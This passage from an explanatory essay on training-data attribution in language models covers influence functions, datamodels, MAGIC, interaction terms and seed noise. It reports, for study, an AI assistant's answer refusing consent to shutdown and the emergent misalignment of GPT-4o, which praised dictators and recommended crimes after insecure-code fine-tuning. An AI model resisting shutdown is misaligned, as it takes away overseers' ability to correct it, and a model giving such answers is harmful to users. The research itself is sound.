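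The derivation also assumes that training reached a single lowest point. A large network has many equally good sets of weights, and developers usually stop before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues used a version of the formula that works at any stopping point, but it estimates how the finished model would change if it were nudged to predict one example better while keeping its weights and other predictions close to what they were. A document that started a circuit early in training, on which later learning depended, could make a big difference to a retrained model and still get a low score. Grosse and colleagues expected their method to miss such effects. They tested their estimates against the nudged model because retraining would have cost too much, and they acknowledged earlier findings that influence functions match retraining poorly in modern networks.

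Even with the formula, a full search requires computing a gradient for every document, which for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Scoring only documents that share words with the model's answer reduces the computation, but it misses the influence of documents that express related ideas in different words. For most of their work, Grosse and colleagues instead scored an unfiltered sample and reused each document's gradient for dozens of answers.

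### The first measurement in large models

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. They traced answers ranging from the name of the first US president to an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For each answer, they estimated how much each training sequence, a passage of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), had raised the answer's probability. On their scale, a sequence with an influence of 1 multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7.

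*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* scanned about 5 million training sequences. For most answers, the influence of the top 500 sequences followed a power law, which means that each time the influence threshold doubles, the number of sequences above it falls by the same factor. A few sequences have far more influence than the rest, and influence declines across the others without a natural cut-off.

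In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 percent of sequences held between 12 and 52 percent of all the positive influence, depending on the answer, much more than the 1 percent they would hold if all sequences mattered equally. But even the top sequences had little influence in absolute terms. In the eight answers plotted for the largest model, influences above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. Producing a whole answer takes much more than that, so the model must have learned each of these answers from many sequences. *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary by Anthropic, where much of this work was done, places the number of influential examples somewhere between a handful and millions, and describes the influence as "still diffuse".

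The percentages are biased by an unknown amount because they leave out sequences with negative influence, which made the answer less probable. If many of the weak scores are random noise, the positive and negative ones would mostly cancel out, and dropping the negative ones makes the positive ones look like a real contribution. Grosse and colleagues suspected for this reason that their figures understate how concentrated influence is, and they knew of no good way to correct them.

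The power-law exponents in the paper, such as 2.28 for the shutdown answer, are no basis for calculating more exact shares, because the paper's formula and commentary imply different conventions. In the formula, the exponent describes how fast the number of sequences above a given influence falls, and a value of 2.28 would make the variance of the influences finite. The commentary says the variance is infinite, which is true only if 2.28 is the exponent of the density, which is larger by one than the exponent in the formula. The two readings imply very different degrees of concentration. The fits also cover only the top 0.01 percent of the sequences.

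The influential sequences also changed with the size of the model. For the shutdown answer, the smallest model's top sequences shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were unrelated in meaning. One was about the Anglican church in colonial America. The largest model's top sequences included a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst in the desert. These shared a theme with the answer but few of its words. So a developer who wanted to remove the causes of such an answer from a large model's training data could not find them by searching for phrases.

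### From shares to an effective number

We can turn these shares into a limit on the effective number of causes. Take a million training examples, and suppose that the top 10,000 hold half the influence. The sum of squared effects is smallest, and the effective number therefore largest, if the examples within each group are equally strong. With a total influence of 1, each of the top 10,000 then has an effect of 0.5/10,000 and each of the other 990,000 has an effect of 0.5/990,000:

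effective number ≤ 1 / (0.5²/10,000 + 0.5²/990,000) ≈ 40,000

If the top 10,000 examples have only 12 percent of the influence, the same calculation gives about 450,000. These shares are close to the two ends of the range Grosse and colleagues found. Both results are upper limits because, as the power laws show, some examples within the top group are much more influential than others.

The limits also grow with the amount of training data. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar, which compresses gradients enough to score an entire corpus. Without first filtering passages for shared words, they used it on an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on 365 million passages of web text. If the top 1 percent of that corpus held half the influence on some answer, the limit would be about 14 million.

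### What a long list costs

The number of documents responsible for a behaviour determines how many experiments it takes to find them. If one document among a million is responsible, 20 training runs are enough to identify it, whereas leaving out one document at a time could take a million. A researcher can number the documents in binary, which takes 20 digits, and train one model for each digit. The first model is trained without the documents whose first digit is 1, the second without those whose second digit is 1, and so on. The behaviour disappears only in the runs that left out the responsible document, so those runs show which digits of its number are 1.

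With several causes the patterns overlap, but the trick still works if there are few enough of them. To find *k* causes among *N* examples, one needs on the order of

*k* ln(*N*/*k*)

training runs, each on a different selection of the examples. This assumes that all other effects are zero and that the effects add up.

| Causes among a million examples | Training runs, roughly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 |
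| 100 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 6,900 |
| 40,000 | 130,000 |

The formula ignores constant factors, which is why its first entry differs from the 20 runs in the example. A laboratory could train 900 small models, but nobody would train 130,000 models of a useful size to explain one behaviour. Real data would be harder still, because the weaker effects outside the top 40,000 are not zero and would disturb the measurements.

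*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only a few training examples influence a given answer. Its method imitates training runs on subsets of the data, which takes much less computation than performing them. For each of up to 1,000 random subsets, it fits a small adjustment to the finished model's internal activity. The adjustment improves the model's predictions on that subset and disturbs other predictions as little as possible, so it can stand in for the effect of training on the subset. To explain an answer, STRIDE applies the adjustments one at a time and records how each changes the loss on that answer. It then searches for a set of effects, one per training example, that would add up to the recorded changes. Infinitely many sets fit, because there are millions of examples and at most 1,000 measurements. STRIDE chooses among them by penalising the total size of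 the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. They compared the predicted effects of data subsets with results from retraining and got rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The best rival scored 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller models but was too slow for the largest, which took STRIDE about ten hours on one graphics chip. Although STRIDE did best in this test, a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the ranking.

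For a typical answer, STRIDE gave non-zero effects to about 55 pretraining examples out of more than a million. That count depends on the method's penalty, which forces most effects to zero whatever their true sizes, so it isn't strong evidence that only a few examples matter. When Dagli and colleagues applied the method to fine-tuning data, typical answers had between 17,000 and 81,000 examples with non-zero effects, or about a third of each dataset. These counts aren't reliable either. For the largest dataset, which had 250,000 examples, they used only five subsets, so the method could sort the examples into at most 32 groups and couldn't tell apart examples in the same group.

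Two further tests bear on whether the 55 or so examples are the right ones. In the first, Dagli and colleagues trained each of the four pretrained models a little more on the 10, 20 or 50 highest-scoring examples, and compared the change in the answer's probability with the change after extra training on random examples. The twelve differences were close to zero, and two had the opposite sign to the rest.

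In the second test, the experimenters knew the cause in advance. They took problems from a mathematics benchmark, put 100 copies of each into a model's fine-tuning data, and asked the model the same problems. Its accuracy was above 80 percent on the leaked problems and about 10 percent on others. STRIDE placed the leaked text among its extreme scores for 33 percent of these problems. A gradient-based method did so for 62 percent, and the two together did so for 74 percent. Both methods did far better than chance, but each missed the leaked text for many problems, even though the data contained 100 copies of it.

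### Facts and procedures

How widely influence is spread may depend on what the model is doing. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared answers to factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, with step-by-step answers to simple mathematics problems. It ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer, using two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

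For factual questions, the documents that influenced the answer to one question mostly had little influence on the answer to the next. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the questions in the smaller model and 30 percent in the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the answer appeared there in 7 percent of cases in the smaller model and never in the larger. The sample did contain such documents, and a search of the wider collection found many of the intermediate results, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents with little influence.

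Documents that demonstrate a method had more influence on answers to mathematics questions. When a question asked for the slope of a line through two points, the top 100 documents for the larger model always included some that explained how to calculate a slope, either in mathematical notation or in code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others with different numbers. This affects how long a useful list of documents must be, because one list could serve a whole class of such answers, whereas each fact would need its own.

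Ruis and colleagues also found that individual documents had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. They concluded that the models draw on a broader set of documents when they reason. But in the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the influence for mathematics than for facts, which suggests that influence is slightly sparser for mathematics. Both findings can be true, because halving every document's influence leaves the shares, and the effective number, unchanged. Ruis and colleagues suggested that the difference in shares may arise because a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it. They also warned that this difference could be noise, since the top document for the most concentrated mathematical answer had nothing to do with the question.

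Their sample is another reason for doubt, because it contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the models' training data. If mathematical answers depended on a few rare documents, a sample of this size would probably miss them, and the influence of the documents it did include would look weak and widely spread. Ruis and colleagues considered this unlikely for arithmetic with small numbers, and pointed out that the documents they did find were clearly relevant. But a sample cannot rule this out, and the same limitation applies to the shares that Grosse and colleagues reported.

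### What the influential examples contain

A list of causes is more useful if the reader can see what they have in common. Researchers have often judged influence scores by whether the highest-scoring documents look relevant, but a document can look relevant without having had any effect, or have an effect for a reason unrelated to its topic.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) set up a stricter test in *Under the Influence*. They picked a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, where the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property. To focus the scores on the property, they subtracted each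 training sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test sentence from its influence on the right one.

| Property | Share of the top ten that had it, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions beginning with "which" | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
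| Facts linking two names, web and public-domain text | 35% |
| Facts linking two names, Wikipedia | 26% |

The influential sentences without the property were mostly still related to the test example. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help, since its pronoun also refers to the boy. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, many of the top sentences mentioned only Paris. In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the top ten contained just one of the two names and 19 percent contained both. Sentences with one name could be real causes, because a model that has often seen a name is more likely to give it as an answer. Some looked more like errors of the method, which favoured very short fragments such as a place and a date.

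The facts also proved hard to remove. When Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences that supported them, accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points, so only 52 facts in one model and 261 in the other passed their test for depending on the deleted sentences. The researchers used small models and trained each only once.

Plain word matching is a strong competitor to all these methods. BM25, a standard search formula, scores documents by the words they share with a query. It found sentences with the right property every time for "himself" and "herself". Sindlinger and colleagues also note that Chang and colleagues' TrackStar did worse than BM25 at finding passages that state a given fact. This may not be a flaw in TrackStar, because the passages that state a fact may not always be the ones the model learned it from.

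Ranking documents by similarity gives very different results from ranking them by influence. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 documents by both BM25 and influence for 100 prompts. On the model OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11 percent of their documents on average. Chance would give 0.1 percent, so the rankings are clearly related, but they agreed almost completely for some prompts and not at all for others. When Anders and colleagues left the Hessian out of the influence formula, the overlap fell to 1 percent. The documents ranked as most influential therefore depend heavily on how influence is approximated.

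The top of a list can also be misleading. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) studies which training texts influence a model when it states its confidence in an answer. For each question, it compares the influence of retrieved texts about the topic with that of generic texts that merely contain the language of confidence. In OLMo2-13B, the most influential text was a generic one for more than half of the questions, but the average influence of the ten retrieved texts was higher for those about the topic. When the texts were compared in pairs, the generic one had more influence more often. The influence measure saves compute by not using a Hessian, so the details may not hold up, but a sparse list cut to its first entry would have hidden the disagreement between these comparisons.

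### When the measurement blurs the cause

Some of the spread in these studies may come from the method used to measure influence. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents that stated them, so Yu and colleagues knew the correct list of causes. They then varied the number of documents per fact.

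Attribution got worse as the number of documents per fact grew. TRAK, a popular method, found about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10 percent when each had 50. The method Grosse and colleagues had used fell from 70 to 45 percent. Adding documents that resembled the question but contained nothing about the fact made attribution even worse.

Yu and colleagues traced the failure to individual tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole text dilutes their contribution to the score. The usual loss reduces it further. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the gradient for that token contains the factor 1 − *p*. Once the model has learned a fact well and predicts the key token with 99 percent confidence, this factor cuts the token's weight to 1 percent of what it would otherwise be,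 while tokens the model is still unsure about keep most of theirs.

The fix was to use a loss without this factor and to count only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one of the harder settings, with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents mixed in, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by a simple gradient method from 1 percent to 100 percent. On an existing test with real facts, changing only the loss improved predictions of retraining results by a factor of up to 4.9.

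Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. used the usual loss and computed scores for whole passages. The same blurring may have made influence look more evenly spread in their studies than it really is, though nobody has repeated their measurements with the corrected scores. The correction could change their findings only to a limited extent, because a refusal to be shut down probably lacks the clean list of causes that invented facts have by design.

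### Indirect evidence

Retraining can test whether the training examples at the top of an influence ranking matter. In the Yale study *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues ran this test for 15 grammatical phenomena. Their models were small, with 67 million parameters and 2.4 million training sentences from Wikipedia, so it was practical to train 270 more with different sentences removed.

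The models had to give a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair. In one phenomenon, they had to prefer "themselves" to "itself" after a subject like "a lot of patients who can sell some couch". Direct evidence for this rule would be a sentence with the same construction. To find out what else the models learn it from, Dai and colleagues ranked all the training sentences by influence, removed the direct evidence with hand-written rules, and took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They call these the indirect evidence. One such sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the pronoun but no clause inside the subject.

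Then they trained the models again without these sentences, using the same starting weights and the same data order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did, for every phenomenon and in all five models they had started from. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by a median of 0.3.

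Direct evidence, meaning sentences that openly display the construction, made up at most 34 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for one phenomenon and less than 19 percent for the other fourteen. For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 direct sentences did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Dai and colleagues picked the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones for their high scores. Still, a developer who deleted all the direct evidence for a construction would leave most of its most influential sentences in place.

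Much of the indirect evidence shared part of the construction's structure. Indirect evidence met the structural conditions for direct evidence at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences, across the 11 phenomena where Dai and colleagues could measure this. Related phenomena shared 11.7 percent of their evidence on average, compared with 5.8 percent for unrelated ones. When Dai and colleagues grouped the phenomena by shared evidence, without any information about grammar, they recovered three of the five families that linguists had defined. Although there were many causes, a linguist could describe many of them in a few words because they had enough in common.

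The largest losses came mostly in phenomena that the models had barely learned, where a weak preference may depend on a small set of sentences. One exception was a rule about the word "only", which the models had applied correctly in 82 percent of pairs. Removing the indirect evidence for it lowered their accuracy by 42 points more than removing random sentences did. For the typical phenomenon, though, the models kept most of their accuracy without its 60,000 highest-ranked indirect sentences. Either the rest of the corpus contained enough evidence, or the ranking had missed some of the important sentences. Dai and colleagues note that influence functions can overlook redundancy, where several sentences provide the same evidence and removing any one of them changes nothing.

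## Whether the effects of training examples add up and repeat

A list of causes helps a developer control a model only if the effects it lists add up and still hold in the next training run. When training examples are redundant, their effects may not add up, even if every entry in the list is correct. Suppose two web pages, A and B, state the same obscure fact. A model answers a question about the fact correctly with probability 0.9 if its training data contain at least one of the pages, and 0.1 if they contain neither.

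| Pages in the training data | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| Only A | 0.9 |
| Only B | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

If we start with both pages, removing only A or only B doesn't change the probability, so each page has a leave-one-out effect (the change from removing one example and retraining) of zero. But removing both lowers the probability by 0.8. A developer who tested every page separately would conclude that neither page matters, even with no measurement error.

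The sum can also be too large. If the model needs both pages, perhaps because one defines a term that the other uses, removing either page alone causes a drop of 0.8. The separate effects then add up to 1.6, twice the joint effect.

Training examples can be redundant without being copies of each other. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text. The models still learned the construction, apparently from related constructions. However, when Oba and colleagues inserted invented words into training text, models learned how to use them from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

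### Datamodels

Leave-one-out tests miss the two pages because they always remove one page while the other is present. Another approach is to vary the whole training set at random. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. For each test picture they fitted a linear regression:

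predicted output = *θ*₀ + *θ*₁*s*₁ + *θ*₂*s*₂ + … + *θ*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if training picture *i* was in the random half and 0 otherwise, and *θ*ᵢ is the picture's estimated effect. The output is the classifier's score for the correct category minus its highest score for a wrong one, so a positive output means a correct answer. An equation like this is called a datamodel, and it has the same form as the geneticists' additive model, with training pictures in place of variants.

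To test the equations, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 classifiers on each and averaged their outputs. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was above 0.99. It was calculated across thousands of test pictures, so it partly reflects that some pictures are easier than others, but the relationship was also close to linear for individual pictures. In a harder test, they removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training pictures, many of them chosen for their large predicted effects. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98, and it was 0.94 in a second dataset, of satellite images.

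The lists were also good enough to guide interventions. For about half of the test pictures, removing some 200 to 250 well-chosen training pictures, roughly half a percent of the total, was enough to make the classifiers wrong on average. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The removal only had to cancel the correct category's lead, so each prediction could have had more causes than the number of pictures removed.

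For the two web pages, a regression on random halves of the training data gives each page a weight of 0.4, because each matters only in the half of cases where the other is missing. The weights add up to 0.8, which is the correct joint effect. But the regression also gives each page a weight of 0.4 if the model needs both pages, so the weights can't be used to tell a redundant pair from a complementary one.

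The regression fails badly when more pages repeat the fact. If ten pages state it, each page affects the probability only when the other nine are missing, which happens in one out of 512 random halves of the training data. The regression therefore gives each page a weight of 0.8/512, or about 0.0016. The ten weights add up to 0.016, but removing all ten pages lowers the probability by 0.8. Web text repeats many facts far more than ten times, so the success of datamodels on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to language models.

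The weights also depend on how much of the data each training set contains. If the sets included 90 percent of all pages instead of half, A and B would each get a weight of only 0.08. If effects were strictly additive, the weights would be the same for any fraction. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted with different fractions were good at predicting the effects of different kinds of removal, which suggests that the effects of the pictures in their training data added up only approximately.

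### Predicting one particular run

Because training 300,000 large language models is infeasible, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses a derivative to obtain one weight per example. It fixes the seed and the data order, so that the outcome depends only on the data, and calculates exactly how the finished model's output would change if each example counted slightly more or less.

The calculation runs backwards through training. At each step, it determines how a small change in the model's state would affect the final output, and how much each example in that step's batch contributed to the state. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions over all the steps. Unlike the usual influence-function formula, this method doesn't require training to have reached a minimum of the loss, and it includes each example's effect on what the model learned afterwards.

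Researchers usually judge such methods by the linear datamodeling score. They draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each and measure its output on a test question. They also predict each output by adding up the influences of the examples in the subset. The score is the rank correlation between predictions and measurements, averaged over many test questions.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters they had fine-tuned on instructions. Earlier methods, including the one Grosse and colleagues had used, scored at most about 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than chance for Gemma-2B.

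A single MAGIC calculation gives predictions for every possible subset of the training data, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out. But each test question needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The 2026 paper builds on MAGIC to handle many test questions.

MAGIC also requires the result of training to change smoothly as an example's weight changes, and with many standard training recipes it doesn't. One remedy is to treat the model after the first few hundred steps as the starting point, but this leaves out the influence of examples used in those steps.

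A score of 0.97 is impressive but provides little evidence about duplicates. If each random subset leaves out 1 percent of the data, two given pages will both be missing from only about one subset in 10,000. MAGIC's accuracy also declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20 percent, which they attribute to curvature. When a small change doubles in size, the separate effects double but the interactions between pairs quadruple. A simple sum therefore works best for small, scattered changes, whereas a developer who wants to eliminate a behaviour is more likely to remove many similar documents at once.

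### Adding the interactions

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the ordinary influences and add a term for every pair of examples. Let *s*ᵢ be the estimated shift in the model's weights from removing example *i*, and let φ be the loss on some test. Their estimate for removing a group is

change in φ ≈ Σᵢ ∇φᵀ*s*ᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢᵀ*C* *s*ⱼ

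where *C* is the curvature of φ. The first part is the sum of the ordinary influences. In the second part, a pair usually counts positively if its two examples shift the weights in similar directions, and negatively if they shift them in opposite directions.

Suppose a model has one weight and a test loss of ½*d*², where *d* is the weight's distance from its best value. The weight starts at this value, and removing either of two examples moves it up by 1. The slope of the loss is zero at the start, so the ordinary influences predict no change. But removing one example raises the loss by 0.5, and removing both raises it by 2, because *d* is then 2. Each example contributes 0.5 of that increase, and their interaction contributes 1. If the two removals moved the weight by 1 in opposite directions, removing both would leave the loss unchanged.

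Each pair's term can be computed from the shifts of its two members, so a list for a million examples needs only a million entries, not one for every pair, though each entry is now a long vector instead of one number.

Heo and colleagues tested the estimate on six combinations of small models and datasets. They used groups of similar examples, for which simple sums are least accurate. They removed each group, retrained the model and compared the result with the prediction. The interaction terms improved the rank correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67. Without these terms, the correlation was close to zero in the hardest cases.

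They also used the method to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. From a pool of about 270,000 examples, they selected 13,534 for each of seven tasks.

| How they chose the examples | Average score on seven tasks | Score on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest ordinary influence | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Influence with interactions | 66.9 | 52.7 |

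The examples with the highest individual influence made a worse training set than random ones. Heo and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. In their experiments with small image classifiers, choosing by ordinary influence produced training sets drawn from only a few categories, while the method that accounts for interactions between examples chose sets about as varied as random ones. On school mathematics, however, two methods that only looked for texts similar to the task did better than the interaction method, scoring about 58.

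The new terms describe how the test loss responds to a shift in the weights, but they still leave out some interactions because they assume that the shifts from removing different examples add up. That assumption fails for the two web pages, since removing one may hardly move the weights as long as the other remains. An earlier method by Basu and colleagues tries to correct the shifts, but it proved unstable. When Heo and colleagues added it to their own estimate, the results either barely changed or became much worse.

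### Additivity in genetics

Geneticists have had much less trouble with interactions. Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) predicted 28 traits of people in the UK Biobank from their DNA, using both linear regression and neural networks, which can represent interactions between variants. They found evidence of small non-additive effects, but linear regression made better predictions than the neural networks, with or without information about people's environments.

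Even some of the small effects may not be real interactions. A study may have missed the variant that affects a trait and measured only two neighbouring variants that people often inherit with it. The two neighbours together can predict the hidden variant better than either alone, and a neural network will fit this as an interaction. However, the networks' poor results do not rule out interactions, because a very large number of tiny ones would be hard to learn from any existing dataset.

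Genes can interact inside a cell even when additive predictions work well for a population. People differ by many variants with small effects, and predicting their traits is much like predicting what happens when a random 1 percent of the training data is missing. Disabling a whole gene is a larger intervention, and a backup gene may make up for the loss, as page B does for page A. In both fields, an additive list can therefore work well for small, scattered differences and still mislead someone planning a large intervention.

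### When noise hides an effect

Even if the effects of training examples add up perfectly in one training run, they may not be the same in the next. Training the same model on the same data with a new random seed changes its outputs, often by much more than removing one document would.

Suppose that removing a document raises the loss on some question by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. A researcher who trains *n* models with the document and *n* without it can estimate the effect with a standard error of

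0.01 × √(2/*n*)

To bring this down to 0.0005, half the size of the effect, *n* must be 800. The researcher would have to train 1,600 models to detect the effect of one document. Using the same seeds for both groups can reduce this number, but only if the noise affects both runs of a pair in a similar way.

Better attribution methods cannot remove this noise. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

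average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance between runs

A better list of influences reduces the first part. The second would remain even if the list were perfect.

Fixing the seed makes the second part zero, and the effects of single examples are then fairly predictable. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on 512 short passages. They then replayed the same run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The best method, which also tracks how the optimizer carries information over from earlier steps, predicted the resulting changes with an average rank correlation of 0.845. MAGIC reached 0.833. These figures apply to one particular run, and a passage's effect may be different with another seed.

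### Effects on the distribution of outcomes

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how removing an example changes that distribution. A method may predict this change correctly even if its predictions correlate poorly with the difference between two individual runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy", in reply to earlier researchers who had concluded that influence functions were failing because they could not predict leave-one-out retraining.

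They define the influence of an example as

influence = difference between (outcomes with the example) and (outcomes without it)

where both sets of outcomes are distributions over runs. The difference can be a change in the average, as in most earlier work, or a change in the variance. It can also be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the outcomes in one distribution to turn it into the other.

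The choice matters because an example can have a large effect without changing the average. Suppose every training run with a certain document produces a model that answers harmfully half the time. Without the document, half the runs produce a model that always answers harmfully, and half produce one that never does. The average is 50 percent in both cases, so the document's influence is zero by the usual measure. But the difference would matter a great deal to a developer who trains only one model.

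Mlodozeniec and colleagues found milder cases of this in small networks. In a regression with one input, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They also identified handwritten digits whose removal from a training set would change an output's variance but hardly affect its mean, and confirmed this by retraining.

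Their framework also justifies the influence-function formula under weaker conditions than the usual derivation, which assumes that the loss has a single lowest point. They proved that an exact calculation through the whole training run approaches the formula if training lasts long enough and ends in any local minimum. On a small regression problem, the predictions from the calculation and the formula had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The proof also requires step sizes that shrink in a particular way, and large language models usually don't meet its conditions because their training is stopped early.

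*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually thorough test of single-example effects averaged over seeds. Its method compresses the gradients of training examples so that influence functions need less storage. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 1,024 Wikipedia passages, and on 50 sets that each left out a different, randomly chosen passage. They repeated these 51 runs with 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and data order, and the remaining passages stayed in their original batches. Li and colleagues then averaged the effect of each removal on 487 test passages over the 50 seeds and compared it with the predicted influence.

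The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method of the same type. These predictions were much better than chance, but a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation in the ranking. Some of the shortfall may come from noise that remained after averaging. The reported confidence interval for LoRIF, 0.385 to 0.408, covers uncertainty from the choice of test passages, but not from the choice of which 50 training passages to remove.

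This is well below Liu and colleagues' 0.845, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues followed a single run, and their best method used information from every step, while LoRIF uses only finished models. The experiment was also an easy case in one respect, because each passage made up a thousandth of the training data. In a web corpus with hundreds of millions of documents, the effect of one document would usually be far smaller and harder to distinguish from noise.

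Li and colleagues also computed linear datamodeling scores for GPT-2 on about 230,000 passages, using random halves of the data. LoRIF scored up to 0.34. Grosse and colleagues' method scored 0.39 but took 20 hours to process the questions, while LoRIF took less than five minutes.

### From small models to large ones

Experiments with thousands of training runs are practical only for small models, so it matters whether the results also hold for large ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten collections of text. Six of these each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and data-selection methods picked the other four. For each of six test sets, Khaddaj and colleagues checked whether the collections that gave a small model a low loss also gave the largest model a low loss.

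The losses of models with 57 million parameters mostly correlated strongly with those of the 760-million-parameter models, although training the small models took 1/175 as much computation. The correlation held on some tests even when the small models answered no better than chance. It was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests, and the smallest models predicted results on these tests poorly.

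This is useful for someone deciding whether to add Wikipedia to a training set, but whole collections of text differ from each other much more than two versions of a corpus that differ by one document. Khaddaj and colleagues tested the influence of individual examples only in image classifiers. They estimated influences in small classifiers and used them to predict how the largest one would respond to changes in its training data. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the linear datamodeling score was 0.21 with influences from the largest model itself and 0.19 with influences from models a thousand times smaller. The smaller models did almost as well, but even a score of 0.21 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in the ranking. Khaddaj and colleagues caution that more accurate methods might behave differently.

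Influences may not carry over to larger language models. Khaddaj and colleagues trained only language models smaller than the smallest one Grosse and colleagues studied. In that smallest model, the influential passages merely shared words with the answer. The results from Khaddaj and colleagues therefore don't show whether influences carry over once a model has begun to pick up themes.

Polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many variants, have a similar problem in new populations, as the height list did outside European ancestry. The estimated effects are most of what fails to carry over, because many listed variants are only markers for a nearby variant that affects height. A marker that has a correlation of 0.9 with that variant captures 0.9², or 81 percent, of the variance it contributes. In a population where the correlation is 0.4, the marker captures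 only 16 percent.

Retraining tests avoid the problem of markers because the experimenter removes the example itself. But an example's effect depends on the rest of the training data. Page A has an effect of 0.8 in a corpus without page B and no effect in a corpus that contains B. A developer who switches to a new corpus may therefore have to measure the effects again, even if the model and seed stay the same.

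## Emergent misalignment as a test case

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model broadly harmful, is much easier to study by retraining than anything a model learns from a web-sized corpus. The training set has only a few thousand examples, the experimenters know what is in it, and the training is short enough to repeat dozens of times.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a set of 48, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. In *Transplanting, inverting,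 and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) give a rate of about 50 percent for the more recent GPT-4.1.

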